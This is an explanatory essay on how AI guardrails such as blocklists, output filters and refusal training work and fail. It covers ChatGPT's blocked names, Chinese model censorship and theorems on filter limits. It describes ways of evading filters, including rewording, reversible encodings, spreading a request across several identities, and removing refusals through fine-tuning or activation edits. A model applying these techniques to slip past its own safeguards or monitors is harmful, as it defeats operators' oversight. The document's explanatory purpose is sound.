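# Name and keyword guardrails and the AI capabilities they leave in place

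## What a guardrail checks and what a model can do

A guardrail is any mechanism meant to stop an artificial intelligence model from producing certain content. Some guardrails are separate programs that check text on its way into or out of the model. Others are refusals that developers train into the model itself. Many react to a *surface identifier*, a feature of the text such as a person's name, a listed keyword, an exact string or a familiar phrasing. For example, ChatGPT at one time broke off answers that contained certain personal names. The model may still hold the text or knowledge that such a guardrail is meant to withhold, and watching the guardrail work does not show whether the model does.

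### Weights, training and memorized text

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that computes with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections between nodes in a neural network, which training adjusts whenever the model makes mistakes. In pretraining, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which gives it a broad base of information. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights through further training, either to improve the model at some task or to change how it responds. Refusal training does the latter by reinforcing refusals.

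The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes the model as a function f_θ, where θ stands for the weights. The function takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "once upon a", for example, a model trained on fairy tales will give "time" a high probability. A separate sampling procedure, g, picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The weights do not change during this process.

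Most of what a model learns is general, but it also memorizes some of its training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann count a piece of training data as *memorized* when one can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes memorization as a peak in the model's probability distribution so sharp that one continuation dominates the alternatives. *Regurgitation* is when memorized text appears in the model's output, whatever the user intended. *Extraction* is a deliberate attempt to make that happen.

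No one can currently locate a given paragraph in a model's weights, so researchers study memorization mostly through extraction. A valid extraction shows that the text was in the model, but a failed one shows only that the prompt and sampling procedure used did not produce it. Lemley and Cooper warn against treating a failed extraction as proof that the text is absent.

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data or learned certain knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two aims: removing the effect of training data from the model, and suppressing content in its outputs. A model has no equivalent of a database's delete command, so the strict way to remove a document is to train a new model from scratch without it, which is often prohibitively expensive for a large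 model. Most unlearning methods for generative models therefore try to suppress content in the outputs instead.

### One request through a guarded system

A user types into a system, and the model is one part of it. In the safety report's example, ChatGPT is a system that combines the GPT-5 model with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Suppose a user sends a question to a system with every common safeguard switched on.

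The user's question first goes to an **input filter**, a program that normally receives the user's text and nothing from inside the model. The simplest version is a blocklist, a list of names or terms that trigger blocking. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, a manual page for Amazon's Bedrock service, describes one that holds up to 10,000 entries of at most three words each and looks for exact matches. Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI* also allows patterns, so one entry can cover several spellings. A more elaborate filter is a classifier, a trained model that judges whether a text falls in a forbidden category. The standard classifiers in Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* grade hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a four-step severity scale, and an optional classifier looks for known texts such as song lyrics. If the input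 filter blocks the question, the user gets a stock message or an error instead of an answer from the model.

Next the system adds its **system prompt**, text written by the developer that the model receives along with the user's question. It might include an instruction to avoid some subject. The system prompt makes some answers more likely than others by changing the text the model continues from, but it doesn't inspect anything. Bogen and colleagues call the results generally imprecise.

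Then the **model** generates its answer from the system prompt and the conversation. A model that has had refusal training may decline, because the training has raised the probability of "I can't help with that" after certain kinds of requests. It generates a refusal token by token, like any other text. This is the only stage described here whose guardrail is in the model's weights.

The **output filter** runs last, on the answer the model has written. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, it can replace the answer with a stock message, mask the sensitive parts, or pass the text on unaltered. Under the billing rules on the same page, the customer pays only for the check when a guardrail blocks a prompt, but also pays for the model's work when it blocks a response, because the model has already written the answer. On Microsoft's service, an application can also show an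 answer while the model is still writing it, in which case the filter may cut it off after the user has read the beginning. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request completes without it.

Real systems vary this scheme. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes trained refusals, classifiers around the model and offline detection of misuse. Some of the classifiers read the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer) as well as the text. Such a classifier has more information to use than a word list, but it still leaves the model's weights θ unchanged. In the notation above, a filter is one more function placed before f_θ, after g or alongside them.

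A request can therefore end in four ways, which *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) records separately: the input is blocked, the model refuses, the output is blocked, or the model answers. The first three may look much the same to the user, but they differ considerably as evidence about the model. A blocked input provides no evidence of what the model would have written. A refusal is evidence about the model's trained behaviour. A blocked output suggests that the model produced the unwanted content, unless the filter made a mistake.

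### Three claims about what does not come out

"The AI won't give you X" can mean at least three things.

The **system-output claim** is that the deployed system, including its filters, does not output X for a given user on a given day. OpenAI, for example, planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first, and it applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky, so the claim could be true for some accounts but not others.

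The **tendency claim** is that the model, without its filters, tends not to output X. Refusal training aims to make this true. Research on AI evaluation makes a corresponding distinction between capability and propensity. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) define capability as what a subject can do and propensity as what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is showing it.

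The **capability claim** is that the model cannot produce X. Its opposite is a *latent capability*, knowledge or skill that the weights hold but that does not appear in the model's ordinary behaviour. Taken literally, "cannot" is too strict a standard, because a model gives some probability, however small, to a vast range of texts, and it generalizes. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer can delete every document containing a telephone number and retrain, and the new model may still produce that number because it has learned what telephone numbers look like. A more workable standard is that the model should be no better at producing X than a *retrained reference model*, one trained from scratch without the data in question. Someone must still decide which data to leave out, which is hard for a diffuse subject. To remove the character Spiderman from an image model, for example,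 a developer would have to decide whether to also remove photographs of people in Halloween costumes.

The capability claim, that a model lacks certain knowledge, nearly implies the other two claims. But a system with web access can fetch a passage that its model never contained, and a user can paste the missing knowledge into the prompt. The reverse inferences fail, since a system that gives no answer may contain a model that would give one, and a model that declines may still have the answer stored.

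### A worked example: the filter and the novelist

In this hypothetical example, a model has learned about the life and books of an invented novelist, Ida Marrow, in pretraining. The operator of a chat service wants to keep information about her from its users, so it installs an output filter whose only rule is to delete every answer containing the string "Ida Marrow". There is no input filter, special system prompt or refusal training on the subject. Four users ask the service questions.

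| Question | What the model writes | Full name in the answer? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did Ida Marrow publish in 1987? | Ida Marrow published *The Salt Clerk* in 1987. | Yes | Caught |
| What did the novelist Marrow publish in 1987? | Marrow published *The Salt Clerk* that year. | No | Missed |
| What else did the author of *The Salt Clerk* write? | She also wrote a memoir, *Low Water*. | No | Missed |
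| Which club did the goalkeeper Ida Marrow play for? | Ida Marrow kept goal for Dray Rovers. | Yes | Wrongly blocked |

The filter followed its rule in all four cases. It caught one of the three answers that the operator wanted to stop, and it deleted a harmless one about a footballer. A *missed case* (a false negative) is unwanted content that gets through, and a *false alarm* (a false positive) is acceptable content that the guardrail stops. Both occurred here because the rule checks for a string of ten characters rather than whether the answer is about a particular woman.

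Even the caught answer was caught partly by luck. The filter checks answers but not questions, so it would have allowed the reply if the model had told the first user, "That was *The Salt Clerk*".

The operator can list "Marrow" on its own, which blocks the answer to the surname question but also every answer about bone marrow and quite a few recipes. It can add the book titles, but then it has to think of all of them. Or it can replace the list with a classifier that judges whether an answer is about the novelist. The classifier might well block the description and allow answers about the goalkeeper, but it will also wrongly block some answers and wrongly allow others. The threshold the operator sets determines which mistake is more common.

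The operator's rule did not change the model's weights, and the same weights produced all four answers. If the operator deletes the rule, the first user can ask again and get the title. So the system-output claim holds for the string "Ida Marrow" but fails for the facts about her. The tendency claim and the capability claim are both false, because the model answered every question it got.

Suppose the operator drops the filter and fine-tunes the model to decline questions about the novelist. Unlike the filter, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. If the training works, the model refuses all three questions about her, and the tendency claim becomes true. The capability claim remains unsettled, because the refusals look the same whether fine-tuning erased the biography or only taught the model to decline questions about her. Some unlearning tests cannot even distinguish a model with changed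 weights from an unchanged model with a name filter.

### Who can get past what

How much the difference matters depends on what a person can do to the model. Evaluators commonly describe this access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines the terms in some detail.

A **user of a chat service** has black-box access, meaning she can send text and read the replies. She can reword her question, switch to the surname, describe the book, or supply facts of her own, but every attempt passes through any safeguards the operator has installed. Most outside evaluators have similar access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Users and evaluators with this access can disprove the system-output claim with a single counterexample, but they cannot easily tell which stage caused the system not to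 answer.

A **customer with fine-tuning access** can train a version of the model on data he chooses, usually without holding the weights. This is a form of grey-box access. It lets him change the model's tendencies, including its trained refusals, although the provider may keep its filters in place. Grey-box access can also include the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. He could use these to check whether the model gives *The Salt Clerk* a much higher probability than other continuations of "In 1987 Marrow published", without waiting for the title to appear in an answer.

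A **holder of the weights** has white-box access and can do all of this and more. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, while developers of closed-weight models keep them and give customers access through an interface. A holder running the model on her own machine can choose the system prompt and sampling procedure, read or edit the internal activations, and fine-tune the model. The operator's output filter is absent unless she installs it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that anyone with the weights can trivially disable or bypass add-on guard models. Safeguards inside the weights take more effort to remove, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people with the skill to fine-tune can often reverse those too. *Tamper resistance* is how well a safeguard survives such changes.

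*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) argues that filters are enough when people outside the company can use the model only through its interface. The paper grants that prompts and filters leave the weights unchanged, and so fail any definition of unlearning that compares the model with a retrained one. But users who see only outputs can be harmed or helped only by outputs, and fine-tuning has not been conclusively shown to be more robust. The argument seems right for ordinary users, and the paper's threat model excludes anyone who adapts their questions to the answers they get. It is weaker against persistent rewording, and it doesn't help where a law requires removal of the data themselves or where people outside the company have the weights.

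## Names and political topics blocked in deployed chatbots

Ordinary users, who have the least access to how chatbots work internally, discovered the best-known name filter when they saw ChatGPT stop at certain names. From the way it stopped, they worked out roughly what was causing it. Researchers have since made more systematic studies of Chinese chatbots that refuse or withdraw political answers. They have been able to learn more about these chatbots because some of the developers publish their models' weights.

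### Six names that stopped ChatGPT

In early 2023, members of the public told Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, that ChatGPT was naming him among the people found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia, an arm of the country's central bank (Fortune, 2023). Hood had worked there, but his lawyers said he was the one who reported the bribes, and he was never charged. He threatened to sue for defamation. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. By the middle of 2023, however, ChatGPT was breaking off at the name "Brian Hood" itself, not just at the false statements.

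Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, made a similar complaint that April. He wrote that ChatGPT had accused him of sexual harassment on a trip that never took place and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist.

The blocks attracted little attention until late November 2024, when Reddit users asked why ChatGPT could not produce the name "David Mayer". Within days, people trying other names had a list of six: Mayer, Hood, Turley, Jonathan Zittrain (a Harvard professor who studies internet governance), David Faber (the name of a CNBC reporter, among others) and Guido Scorza (a board member of Italy's data-protection authority). For 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, a reporter typed the names of Mayer, Turley and Zittrain into prompts. ChatGPT gave an error message and ended the chat wherever the name appeared, even in the middle of a conversation.

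An OpenAI spokesperson declined to discuss individual cases but said that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy, Deccan Herald reported. On December 3, the company said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, which ChatGPT could output by then. The other five names still produced errors when The Independent published *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* and when Entrepreneur published its article. OpenAI lifted the Mayer block without announcing it and could change the rest of the list the same way, so these tests are reliable only for the week in which people ran them.

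### Where the check sat

OpenAI's statements mention a tool but do not say where in the system it ran. The reported behaviour narrows this down a good deal.

According to a report in the AI Incident Database, when people asked a chatbot who David Mayer was, it began to answer and then stopped, and an error message replaced the text. This suggests that a filter was checking the output while the model was writing it. An input filter would have stopped the question before the model wrote anything, and a model trained to refuse would have written a polite refusal.

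The reversed name is even stronger evidence of an output filter. 404 Media reports that the error also appeared when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. A filter looking for exact matches in the prompt would have missed this, because the prompt does not contain the string "David Mayer". An output filter could catch the name once the model began to write it. This would also explain why the name seemed to trigger the error anywhere in a prompt, since a chatbot usually repeats the name it has been asked about. OpenAI may have checked prompts as well, but the reports can be explained without that.

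The check matched a string of text, regardless of whom it named. ZME Science found that ChatGPT would talk freely about "David de Rothschild", the banking heir whose full name is David Mayer de Rothschild, but would crash when generating the exact string "David Mayer". The invented filter for the novelist Ida Marrow, which missed every answer that used only her surname, would have behaved the same way.

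Ars Technica reported that the names had no effect in OpenAI's API, which developers use to send requests to the models, or in its Playground, a site for developer testing. If OpenAI had trained the model to avoid these names, developers should have had the same trouble. The comparison is not conclusive, because the app and the API may serve different versions of a model, and Ars Technica does not say which versions it compared. But it is implausible that OpenAI trained one version specially to suppress six names when a short list would have the same effect. The quick fix for "David Mayer" also fits a change to a list better than retraining.

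The consumer app most likely checked the model's output against a list of exact strings. The model could produce the names, and did so when accessed through the API.

### Why these names

The motive is much less certain, and two publications disagreed about it. In Ars Technica, Benj Edwards traced the filter to the Hood settlement and thought the other names were probably there because of complaints about false statements. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* replied that Edwards "falsely claims" to know the reason and had little more than speculation, like everyone else. Edwards wrote in the comments under the article that the filter dated from April 2023 and existed to stop ChatGPT from inventing things about people. He added that OpenAI read his articles and had not disputed this.

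Edwards's explanation is the more convincing one for Hood, because the block appeared soon after the threat. Techdirt itself says that one of its readers noticed it about a month later. But OpenAI's silence does little to confirm the explanation, since the company was declining to comment anyway, and the explanation is progressively weaker for the other names. Turley had complained in public, but he told 404 Media that he had filed no lawsuit and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza had written about using European data-protection law to have his data deleted, a different kind of grievance. Zittrain had made no known complaint and had no idea why he was on the list. Nobody has offered more than a guess about Faber.

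Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, but ChatGPT handled his name normally when Ars Technica tried it. Evidently, a complaint was not enough to get a name blocked, even if it reached a court.

Internet users concluded that the blocked name "David Mayer" referred to the Rothschild heir, who told *The Guardian* that he had never asked for his name to be removed. Techdirt thought a more likely match was a theatre historian who had once been confused with a Chechen militant on terrorist watch lists. If OpenAI is right that the name was flagged by mistake, the block may not have been meant for any particular David Mayer.

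The Independent asked ChatGPT for an explanation, and it suggested privacy concerns, data biases and incomplete datasets. This answer can only be a plausible guess and has no value as evidence, because a filter that runs after the model gives the model no record of what the filter did or why.

### What the blocks cost other people

Many people are called David Mayer. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* mentions a user who changed their name to David Mayer in ChatGPT's settings, but the chatbot would not acknowledge it. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list and has a student named David Mayer. The sorted list would contain the blocked name, even though the task has nothing to do with anyone's reputation.

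A hard-coded name also lets strangers interrupt someone else's session. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type into an image of a mathematical equation. ChatGPT stopped when it read the image, and a user who had not noticed the name would not have known why. Ars Technica predicted that a website owner could also stop ChatGPT from processing a page by adding a blocked name to it.

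Hood's case shows another drawback of blocking names. A block on his name stops a chatbot from repeating the false story he objected to, but also from telling the true one, that he exposed the bribery.

Chatbots have continued to block names and political topics since 2024, though the better-documented recent cases involve other companies. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared how often chatbots refuse questions about political figures. Google's Gemini, used through its ordinary interface, had a clearly higher refusal rate than the others, which the study attributes to its safety filters. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) asked models about company reports. Ralph Lauren's annual filing in the United States mentions business disruption from the Hong Kong protests, and this triggered the content filters of two Chinese providers,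 Zhipu and Moonshot, even though the questions were about finance. Such refusals were rare, occurring in 18 of 23,736 attempts with Chinese models, and most followed the mention of a Chinese political leader in the documents supplied.

### Political answers from Chinese services

Chinese companies have a legal reason to install such filters. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese, and repeated the full set in 100 separate conversations with all but one model. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than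 2.8%. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, which is evidence against the Chinese models simply being less capable or more prone to refuse in general.

Some answers were worse than refusals. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek also declined to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall. Pan and Xu think this may be because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

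Their main figures come from APIs. In manual tests, they also saw Baidu's Ernie Bot tell the user to change the subject and then erase the whole conversation, which an API audit of single answers does not capture. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes similar behavior in DeepSeek's official app, where filters on the company's servers monitor questions and answers and interrupt or overwrite the sensitive ones. As with the name David Mayer, an overwritten answer suggests that the model had produced the material.

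In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's answers with the reasoning text it writes before them. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China and asked R1, through DeepSeek's API, to comment on each. Four requests returned the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight returned nothing, which suggests a filter. On 72 other topics, R1's reasoning used the topic's keywords but its answer contained none of them. None of the 20 control topics produced either result. The 72 cases suggest that R1 knows more about these topics than its answers show, but only weakly, since a model can repeat keywords from the question without knowing anything about the subject. They also don't show whether the change came from the model's training or from some step between the reasoning and the answer.

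### The same model, hosted and downloaded

When a researcher runs downloaded weights outside the company's service, any remaining refusal must come from the weights or from something the researcher added.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected about 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censored and that three models from American companies did not treat as unsafe. The censorship persisted in the version that DeepSeek distributes for local use, so at least part of it is in the weights. In 97.3% of these cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and produced a stock passage in praise of China or its policies instead of refusing openly.

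When run on its own, Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the same 10,030 prompts. Naseh and colleagues found the same model much stricter on Alibaba's official chat site, although they give no refusal rate for the site. Much of the reticence a user would see there therefore came from the service rather than the model. The count of 13 probably understates the model's own reticence, because the researchers chose the prompts for R1's sensitivities rather than QwQ's and the count includes only clear refusals.

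Two Chinese companies, presumably under the same rules, put their restrictions in different places. The difference matters to anyone who builds on the models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, point out that a restriction in the service affects only that provider's service, while one in the weights is present wherever the weights are used.

Liu and colleagues also tested how much a country's name affects refusals. They gave ten models requests that were identical except for the setting, which was China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China, so the place name alone could change the outcome. But a simple keyword blocklist could not explain the full pattern, because requests for help organizing people were refused more often than requests that only expressed an opinion,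 even when the people were to gather peacefully in support of the government.

Some evidence suggests that the restrictions enter the weights during the training after pretraining, when developers shape a model's answers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the pretrained base version of a Qwen model to reproduce the internal activations of the finished chat version on harmless text. The two then matched nearly everywhere except on prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects. The same procedure produced no such exception in a pair of Llama-2 models. The paper notes that this does not show that the developers intended this particular effect.

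### What the censored models still knew

When a refusal comes from a model's weights, developers may have trained the model to avoid the subject, or the model may never have learned much about it. The second explanation is plausible in China, where, as Pan and Xu note, decades of censorship have left gaps in the Chinese text available for training.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested two Qwen3 models with 90 questions they had written on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. They used an uncensored OpenAI model's answers to compile more than 1,500 facts that good answers might mention. They asked each question ten times and credited a model with a fact if it stated the fact correctly more often than it contradicted it. The smaller model produced 26% of the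 facts initially and 73% after the researchers fine-tuned it on general examples of honest behaviour.

The result is convincing because the fine-tuning data had nothing to do with the censored subjects. The training could not have taught the model what happened in Tiananmen Square, so the additional facts must have been in the weights already. The company Perplexity, by contrast, retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about censored topics to produce R1-1776. In tests by Naseh and colleagues, R1-1776 censored none of the 10,030 prompts, but its new answers could have come from Perplexity's data as easily as from R1's original weights.

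The model may never have learned the remaining 27% of the facts, or the method may have failed to bring them out. Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that the larger model sometimes answered truthfully, so the figures describe subjects on which some knowledge was probably present. No technique they tried eliminated all false answers.

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) intervened in the models' activations instead. He identified a pattern associated with politically sensitive prompts and removed it while the model was answering. Three of the four models he treated then gave accurate accounts. The fourth mostly stopped refusing but substituted the wrong historical events. Frank suggests that this model's factual knowledge and censorship are entangled. If he is right, a wrong answer after the restriction is removed is not good evidence that the model lacks the knowledge,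 because the intervention may have damaged its recall.

### What users cannot see from outside

Counting refusals can give a badly misleading picture of how restricted a model is. Frank found that, in one model family, refusals of sensitive questions fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while the slant of the answers towards the Chinese government's account rose to the top of his scale. Judged by refusals alone, the newest model would have looked the least restricted. The scale is rough because a single AI judge did the scoring, but the direction of the change is clear enough.

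A chatbot's answers on political topics can also depend on the language of the question. An evaluation published by NIST, the US standards institute, found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of a set of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but 7% when asked in English. Someone who tried the model only in English would have missed most of this agreement.

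Researchers also have trouble telling which component stopped an answer. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) recorded errors from Alibaba's Qwen3 Max that suggested a filter on the server, but its tests ran entirely through cloud services and could not fully separate the filter's effects from those of the model's weights. Liu and colleagues say their experiments cannot separate the two either, even though they used ten models and carefully matched prompts. An intermediary service can also hide a vendor's filter, so the financial benchmark recorded refusals for each combination of model and access route.

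Tests through the API showed that the model behind ChatGPT could write "Brian Hood", but not whether it would still accuse him of bribery. The training data may never have contained that accusation, since a model can invent a conviction by combining a man's name, his employer and a real court case. If so, OpenAI would have had no false sentence to delete, and the model could have kept its tendency to make the accusation for as long as the filter was in place. Nobody using the app could have found out, because it stopped at his name whether or not the rest of the sentence would have been true.

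## What theory says a filter can and cannot decide

ChatGPT's name filter checked whether a text contained the string "David Mayer", which a computer can always do correctly. But OpenAI presumably wanted to prevent answers that, for example, invented a crime or exposed private details. Since 2023, computer scientists have proved several theorems about whether any filter could reliably detect such answers. How much the theorems matter for a deployed chatbot depends on their assumptions, some of which are very strong.

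### Patterns and meanings

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, define censorship as a function. Let Σ* be the set of all strings that one can build from the model's tokens, and let P be the set of strings that the provider permits. The filter f then works as follows:

f(x) = x if x is in P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise,

where x′ is a permitted substitute such as "I am unable to answer". The definition covers filters on prompts and filters on answers, and it leaves the choice of P to the provider.

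A **syntactic** rule defines P by the form of the string. Examples are "contains no slur from this list" and a filter that looks for exact copies of training text. A **semantic** rule defines P by what the string means, as in "gives no instructions for breaking the law". The operator in the Ida Marrow example wanted a semantic rule but installed a syntactic one. The filter's missed answers and false alarm were strings that the two rules classified differently.

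### Programs and Rice's theorem

Chatbots write programs, and a provider may want to block those that do certain things. A filter can easily check whether a program's text contains "Ida Marrow", but checking whether the program will print that name when someone runs it is much harder, because the program could assemble the name from other data.

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever print "Ida Marrow". For any program A, we can write a new program that runs A silently and prints the name only after A finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program prints the name could therefore tell whether A finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the general form of this argument, which proves Rice's theorem.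 The theorem implies that any property of what programs compute is *undecidable* if some programs have it and others lack it, meaning that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property.

Glukhov and colleagues rightly conclude that a semantic rule about the behaviour of programs makes P undecidable, so no filter can compute f correctly for every string. But Rice's theorem applies only to programs. *Position* (2024), the conference version of their paper, acknowledges this limit, then a few lines later summarizes the result as showing that censoring text by its semantic content is undecidable. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to whether a paragraph is about a certain novelist, because that question doesn't concern what a program computes. The question is hard mainly because nobody has defined exactly what "about" means.

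Although safety is undecidable in general, people can and do prove particular programs safe, as *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) replies that for any algorithm that predicts whether AI agents are safe, one can construct an agent about which it is wrong. The paper argues that limiting the algorithm to a small collection of agents only shifts the difficulty to deciding which agents belong to the collection. But an operator who is willing to turn away some safe programs can make that decision easy, for example by accepting only programs that come with a proof a computer can check.

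*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a model that can output any finite string and proves that an exact filter exists if and only if the set of forbidden strings is decidable. If the set is undecidable, every filter that stops all forbidden strings also stops infinitely many permitted ones. A list of banned phrasings is decidable, so a filter can enforce it exactly. The paper also stresses that the theorem gives no minimum for the average error, because a filter can be wrong about infinitely many strings that no user will ever see.

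### The proof with four harmless strings

Real chatbots produce answers of limited length, and a finite set is always decidable, at least in principle, because one can list its members. Glukhov and colleagues therefore offer another proof that works for bounded answers. It has two premises:

1. The model can apply any reversible rewriting g that the user asks for, so that it outputs g(x) instead of its plain answer x.
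2. If x is forbidden, then g(x) is also forbidden whenever the recipient can undo g, because the recipient ends up with the same information.

Suppose a model can answer only "apple", "fig", "pear" or "plum", and the operator forbids only "fig". A user can ask the model to swap "fig" and "plum" in its answers, so that "plum" means fig. The output filter receives only the word "plum", and the operator cannot tell whether this user has the swap in mind. By the second premise, the filter must therefore forbid "plum". Swapping "fig" with "pear" or "apple" rules out those answers for the same reason.

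So an operator who forbids one string must forbid all four. If the operator forbids nothing, the argument doesn't apply and all four stay permitted. These are the only two consistent policies, so P is either empty or the whole set. The published proof uses equal-sized groups of permitted and forbidden strings instead of the single words used here, and it works for any limit on length.

The conclusion depends heavily on the code being hidden from the filter. There are 24 ways to rearrange four strings. Six turn "fig" into "plum", six turn "apple" into "plum", six turn "pear" into "plum", and six leave "plum" as it is. If a user picked one at random and kept it from the operator, the output would reveal nothing about the plain answer. But most people who ask a chatbot a question want a readable reply. If 99 users in 100 do, a filter that lets "plum" through will rarely be wrong. Under the proof's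 standard, the filter must block "plum" because it might mean "fig", however unlikely that is. This standard is reasonable for a guarantee, but it is a poor guide to how often a filter will fail.

The first premise also requires the model to carry out every possible rewriting without mistakes, which is a strong assumption. Glukhov and colleagues admit that models may not manage this on their own, although models that can run code come closer. This objection has weakened as models have improved. A more lasting objection is that the user normally has to explain the rewriting to the model, and a filter that receives the prompt as well as the answer may find that explanation. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their strict result does not apply to such filters, but they add that working out what a complicated set of instructions will do can itself be undecidable.

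Amer and colleagues find that filters can police bounded outputs exactly. Their result differs from the proof by Glukhov and colleagues because the two use different kinds of policy. Amer and colleagues start from a fixed set of forbidden strings, so a filter can check whether "plum" is on the list. For Glukhov and colleagues, whether "plum" is forbidden depends on what the recipient can decode, which a filter can't determine from the string alone.

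### Permitted pieces of a forbidden whole

A user can also assemble forbidden content from answers that are each acceptable. Glukhov and colleagues write this as w = S({e₁, …, eₙ}), where w is the forbidden whole, the e's are the permitted pieces and S is the structure that joins them.

Suppose the operator's only rule is that no answer may reveal who wrote *The Salt Clerk*. One answer states that *The Salt Clerk* won a certain prize in 1988. Another, in a separate conversation, states that Ida Marrow won that prize in 1988. Neither answer breaks the rule, but a user who knows that the prize has one winner a year can combine them to identify Marrow as the author. A filter that judges one answer at a time can prevent this only by blocking one of two facts that are harmless on their own.

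In principle, even a filter that permits only two different answers lets through one bit of information per answer. The title *The Salt Clerk* has 14 characters, so at eight bits per character, 112 such answers could convey it.

However, the argument also assumes that the user knows S and can tell which pieces to ask for. Every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but a chatbot that supplies the alphabet reveals nothing, because anyone who can put the letters in the right order already has the text. Glukhov and colleagues make this point and say that the practical risk must be assessed case by case.

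Single requests may not reveal misuse, so *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues for monitoring users across separate conversations. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines when this can work. A service can withhold the last piece of a task if it can group all the requests that serve that task. But when one person uses several identities that the service cannot connect, the record looks the same as one left by several unrelated people, so no analysis of the requests can tell the two cases apart.

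Sun and colleagues prove that a defence can still be useful despite the composition argument if innocent users keep stable, recognizable accounts, because new accounts then stand out. This advantage disappears if someone misusing the system can retry after being blocked. They also tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks, allowing each policy to wrongly block at most 1% of similar innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every policy either failed to stop the misuse or exceeded a limit. Monitoring can therefore overcome the composition problem only where the operator has reliable evidence of who is asking.

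### Restricting answers and actions

An operator can get a guarantee by making the set of possible answers small. Glukhov and colleagues suggest using approved templates that people can inspect in advance, such as a fixed sentence for a meeting request with blanks for the time and place. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) likewise notes that exact evaluation is possible for restricted models with inputs of fixed length.

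The guarantee is hard to extend to an ordinary chatbot. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different answers of exactly 100 tokens, which is a finite number but far too many to inspect. In the extreme case, where both questions and answers must follow templates, the system becomes a lookup table and no longer needs a language model.

Access control does not require judging the text. In the scheme that Glukhov and colleagues adapt from computer security, every user, model, tool and file has a security level, and a tool obeys instructions only from sources at its own level or higher. A malicious message can then reach the model but cannot, for example, delete a file. Amer and colleagues make a similar recommendation, based on a proof that a monitor which observes every action of a running program, and can stop each one, can exactly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions.

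These solutions work well for AI agents that operate other software. They help less with names and memorized text, where the harm comes from someone reading the output and there is no later action to intercept. Access control could protect Ida Marrow's biography if it were stored in a separate database, but not facts that the model learned in pretraining, because those are not stored in a separate file.

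### A cheap filter and a costly model

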